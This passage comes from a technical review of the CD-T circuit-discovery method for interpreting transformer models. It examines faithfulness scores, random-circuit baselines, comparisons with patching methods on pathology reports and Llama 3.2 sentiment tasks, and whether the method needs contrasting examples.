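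Chen and colleagues also found a circuit that is harder to reconcile with the hand-found one. It has just three connections, running from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 works against the right name in the full model. A method that returned this circuit would match only one of the 26 heads in the reference. Chen and colleagues set everything else to zero and checked only which of the two names scored higher, which is an easier test to pass than one that also requires the model's usual margin between the names.

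A circuit found by hand may also be a poor reference for sentences unlike those used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that in much larger models, a name circuit sometimes carries over poorly to the same task in different wording, such as when the two names are in a different order.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) avoids some of these problems by rewarding small circuits that preserve the model's performance. Hsu and colleagues, who last revised their paper in March 2025, do not report a MIB score for CD-T. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, have since improved on the benchmark's baselines by averaging the scores that different methods gave each connection, or by taking the highest or lowest. They also improved results by using EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for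 a slower, more precise search, and got the best results when they included that search in the combination.

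## What happens when everything outside the circuit is ablated

A method can match a hand-found circuit and still be wrong, because the earlier researchers may have missed something. A more direct check is to ablate every head outside the circuit and see how well the model still does the task.

In the ICLR version, Hsu and colleagues call the result faithfulness and define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

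Here m is the average score on the task, such as the logit difference between the two names. M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit's heads intact, and ∅ is the model with every head ablated. The MLP layers stay in place in all three. If the full model scores 4, the model without heads scores −1 and the circuit scores 3, then faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

To ablate a head, they mostly set its output to the reference mean, so the test removes β, the same quantity that CD-T tracks.

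Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer. A circuit that leaves out heads 10.7 and 11.10 may favor "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. The goal is to reproduce the model, so a faithfulness of 1.2 is as far off as 0.8.

### Adding heads one at a time

Hsu and colleagues ranked the nodes by each method's scores, before any pruning. They then added nodes to the circuit in that order and measured faithfulness at each size. CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer nodes than EAP on all three tasks.

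The abstract claims this advantage over "the baselines", but the test included only EAP. The paper left out ACDC because scoring every node would have taken hours. It also left out EAP-IG, a stronger method on this measure. Manually found circuits did better than both CD-T and EAP circuits of the same size.

The abstract also says that the circuits "perfectly replicate" the model's behavior, but a faithfulness of 1 can't show that. A circuit might reach 1 while lacking some helpful heads and all of the opposing ones, because the two gaps cancel out. The score is also an average, so a circuit that scores 7 on one prompt and −1 on another has the same average as a model that scores 3 on both, even though the circuit gets the second prompt wrong.

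The ICLR version's appendix gives scores for particular circuits on two of the tasks, measured on 100 examples that the search had not used:

| | Greater-than: score | Greater-than: correct | Docstring: score | Docstring: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.817 | 99.2% | 3.661 | 100% |
| CD-T circuit | 0.761 | 98.1% | 3.235 | 57% |
| Hand-found circuit | 0.768 | 98.9% | 2.884 | 54% |
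| Hand-found circuit with three added heads | – | – | 3.524 | 66% |
| All heads ablated | −2.095 | 0% | −2.095 | 0% |

On the greater-than task, the CD-T circuit keeps nearly all of the model's ability but scores slightly below the hand-found circuit. Ablating most of the MLP layers as well lowers the hand-found circuit's score to 0.727.

The docstring results are much less reassuring. The CD-T circuit has a faithfulness of about 0.93, yet it gets 43% of the prompts wrong. The full model gets none wrong, because Hsu and colleagues kept only prompts that it answers correctly. The larger hand-found circuit has a faithfulness of about 0.98 but still gets 34% wrong. Both circuits must be offsetting their wrong answers with larger margins on other prompts, so finding out whether a circuit gives the model's answers requires checking the answers themselves.

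The table gives the greater-than score without heads as −2.095, which is impossible because the score is one total probability minus another and must lie between −1 and 1. Someone probably copied the figure from the docstring table, where scores are differences between logits and can take that value. As a result, readers can't calculate the greater-than circuit's exact faithfulness from the published table, but the error may not matter much. If the true score without heads is anywhere from −1 to 0, the CD-T circuit's faithfulness is between 0.93 and 0.97.

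### Could a random circuit do as well?

Some random sets of heads will preserve a model's behavior by luck. To rule out luck, Hsu and colleagues used a test that Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024. The test compares a circuit with randomly drawn ones and counts how often it is more faithful. The result, q*, is the minimum share of random circuits that the tested circuit beats.

CD-T's circuits reached q* = 0.8, which means that a CD-T circuit beat at least 80% of the random circuits. The abstract's phrase "80% more faithful than random circuits" is a misreading of the test, because q* does not measure how large the difference was.

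The random circuits were allowed to be much larger than CD-T's own. On the name task and greater-than, the result held against random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's nodes, and on docstring with up to about 80%. The CD-T circuits themselves were much smaller:

- **Name task:** 0.4% of nodes. The nodes here are heads at particular positions, so in a 14-token sentence this would be about eight of 2,016.
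- **Greater-than:** 5.5% of nodes, or eight of 144 whole heads.
- **Docstring:** 31.3% of nodes, which would be ten of 32 heads. The published list has ten entries but names head 1.4 twice, so the real circuit may have nine.

The first figure looks far more impressive than the second mostly because the two are counted in different units. Eight head-position pairs involve at most eight heads, which is about the size of the greater-than circuit.

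Random circuits are also easier to beat than their size suggests. If a task depends on eight particular heads, a random selection of 60% of GPT-2 small's heads would include all eight less than 2% of the time, so nearly every random circuit of that size would lack a head the task needs. The number of draws also matters. Hsu and colleagues repeated the sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits at each size, then q* = 0.8 means eight wins out of ten, and a circuit only as faithful as the median random circuit would win at least eight about 5% of the time.

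So the test makes luck an unlikely explanation for CD-T's results. It provides no evidence on whether CD-T finds better circuits than patching, because the test didn't include any patching methods.

### Path patching on pathology reports

The July 2024 version tested CD-T's circuits against patching. Hsu and colleagues collected 2,907 pathology reports on patients whose prostates were removed at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2001 and 2018. They trained a BERT model to read a report and predict the primary Gleason grade, which describes how abnormal the most common pattern of tumor tissue looks. The model was right 85.8% of the time.

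One circuit was built with CD-T and another with path patching, taking six nodes at each level. CD-T took an average of 1:52:20 per level and path patching took 3:37:26, apparently in hours, minutes and seconds. Path patching took 1.9 times as long, about what one would expect from halving the number of runs with CD-T.

These times are much longer than the "seconds" reported in the ICLR version, which timed searches over whole heads. GPT-2 small has only 144 of those. Here, each node is a head at a single position, and the reports average 471 tokens, so there are roughly 68,000 candidates. CD-T can search at the level of positions, but it is not fast on long texts.

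For faithfulness, this version uses a simpler formula: the circuit's logit for the correct grade divided by the full model's, averaged over 200 reports.

| Circuit | Nodes | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 30 | 46.0% |
| Path patching | 18 | 41.9% |
| Random | 30 | 1.26% |
| Random | 18 | 1.08% |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that CD-T's circuit is more faithful. But it has five levels, compared with three in the path-patching circuit, and with twelve more nodes it scores only 4.1 percentage points higher. To compare the methods fairly, they would have had to cut CD-T's circuit to 18 nodes or extend the path-patching circuit to 30. Path patching might well have scored higher in such a comparison.

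The formula also has a weakness. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the ratio between two logits but not the model's predictions. For example, adding 10 to both logits turns a ratio of 2/4 (50%) into 12/14 (86%). The ICLR formula avoids this by subtracting the score of the model without heads. Here the random circuits recovered only about 1%, which suggests that the starting point was close to zero and the distortion was small. Still, 46% on this scale is not comparable with the faithfulness figures in the ICLR version.

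Both circuits suggested a similar account of how the model works. In the last two layers, the selected heads attended mostly to punctuation and to words that appear near a Gleason score, such as "grade" and "pattern". Heads that attended to the numbers appeared only in layers 7 to 9. The agreement between the circuits is probably better evidence for CD-T than the difference of four points.

### CD-T on ordinary text in larger models

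The three ICLR tasks use sentences built from templates, unlike the pathology reports, which are ordinary documents. In *Mechanisms are Transferable*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) applied CD-T to ordinary text again, and to larger models. To adapt a model to languages with little training data, they found the heads that classify the sentiment of Indonesian reviews, then trained mainly those heads on 25 to 100 examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau.

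They changed CD-T in two ways. They computed the reference mean from ordinary examples, with an equal number for each label (positive, negative and neutral). They also gave the relevance score a sign. At the output, a head's score is its β contribution to the correct label's logit minus its average contribution to the others. For a target inside the network, they use

relevance = β · v / ‖v‖

where v is the direction in the residual stream that raises the correct label's logit relative to the other labels. A head that pushes toward the wrong label now gets a negative score.

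They ran two tests on Llama 3.2, a family of models from Meta, in versions with about one billion and three billion parameters. The first is a form of faithfulness: they set every head outside the circuit to zero and recorded how much of the model's accuracy remained. The second, called knockout, does the reverse. It sets the circuit's heads to zero and records how much accuracy is lost. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. The figures are averages over the five languages:

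| Model | Heads | Accuracy kept with only these heads | Accuracy lost without these heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | CD-T circuit | 56.73% | 34.55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Random | 54.62% | 19.30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CD-T circuit | 63.95% | 16.04% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random | 52.00% | −1.80% |

The knockout results are more convincing than the faithfulness results. Removing the circuit does much more damage than removing random heads, which even helped slightly in the 3B model. The faithfulness results are weak. In the 1B model the circuit barely beats random heads, and in the 3B model a set of heads with relevance scores near zero kept 69.90%, more than the circuit did.

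Part of the problem is that this version of faithfulness doesn't subtract the score a broken model would get. With three labels, guessing is right about a third of the time. Before any adaptation, the 1B model was right on only 39% to 56% of reviews in the four smaller languages, so keeping half of that accuracy isn't impressive. The circuits also had an advantage over the random heads, because Nur'aini and colleagues had pruned them using the same two measures.

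On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the results varied by language. In English, the 1B model lost 50% of its accuracy when the circuit was removed, against 21% when random heads were removed. In Thai, removing random heads reduced accuracy more than removing the circuit did, with losses of 31% and 23%.

Heads that matter most in an ablation test are not necessarily the best ones to train. After training on the target languages, the 3B model averaged 58.68% when Nur'aini and colleagues updated the circuit and 58.70% when they updated random heads outside it.

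They compared their circuits with low-scoring heads, random heads and standard ways of fine-tuning, but not with unmodified CD-T or any patching method. In the closest experiment, on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, they compared their signed score with an unsigned one based only on size, as in the original CD-T. As the search went further back, faithfulness rose steadily with the signed score, but with the unsigned score it rose and fell, and ended up lower. Most of the heads selected with the unsigned score were in the first three layers. This supports their change to the score but doesn't test their change to the reference mean.

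### Does CD-T need contrasting examples?

Papers disagree on whether CD-T needs specially constructed examples. In the ICLR version, Hsu and colleagues write that it requires no "manually-crafted examples". Nur'aini and colleagues say that the original method builds its reference mean from counterfactuals, such as sentences with the names or years swapped, and present their own version as a way to avoid this. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list contextual decomposition among the methods that work without constructing contrasts.

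The disagreement is about the reference mean. CD-T's equations need a mean for the source head, but it can be taken over any set of inputs. In that sense Zhang and colleagues are right. The July 2024 version, for example, took its reference mean from 500 unaltered pathology reports. Nur'aini and colleagues are right about the ICLR experiments, since all three tasks used altered inputs. Hsu and colleagues' own claim holds only in a narrow sense, because although they could generate the altered inputs automatically or take them from earlier work, somebody still had to decide what to alter for each task.

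Whether ordinary examples are good enough depends on what varies between them. Every sentence in the name task repeats a name, so a head that outputs 1 when a name occurs twice and 0 otherwise would have an average output of 1 over ordinary task sentences. Its β would be 1 − 1 = 0, and CD-T would miss it. If the average were taken over sentences with three different names, it would be 0, so β would be 1 and CD-T could trace the head. A head that copies a name such as "Mary" to the output is easier to find, because the name changes between sentences and no single name dominates the average.

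In sentiment classification, the answer varies, so an ordinary average can work, though the classes should be balanced. If a head outputs 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and 80% of the reviews are positive, its average is 0.6. Its β is 0.4 on a positive review but −1.6 on a negative one. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0 and β is 1 or −1. The July 2024 version does not mention balancing the classes for the pathology reports.

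Balancing can't recover a contribution that is the same for every label. A head that helps the model identify the task as sentiment classification might produce nearly the same output on every review, which would leave it with almost no β. Mean ablation wouldn't reveal that the circuit is missing this head, because it would hold the head at its usual output and so preserve its effect. Zero ablation would reveal it by removing that output.

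Even among ordinary examples, the choice of which to use can change the result. Nur'aini and colleagues ran the first round of the search on Qwen2.5-0.5B in two ways. In one, they took the reference mean and the search examples from the text they had used to train the model on the task, and in the other, they took both from held-out text in the same pool. The top-ranked head differed between the two versions in three of four runs, and in one it moved from the last layer to the first. Since the mean and the search examples changed together, the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

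Patching has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which different contrasts for the same task led to different circuits. Their own method searches without contrasts, looking for what a model's gradients have in common across paraphrases of a prompt. But they still evaluate the resulting circuits by replacing activations with values from corrupted inputs. In the ICLR version, Hsu and colleagues also rely on altered inputs, which supply both the reference mean for the search and the values for the ablation test. A poor choice of contrast could therefore cause CD-T to miss a head and keep the test from revealing the omission.
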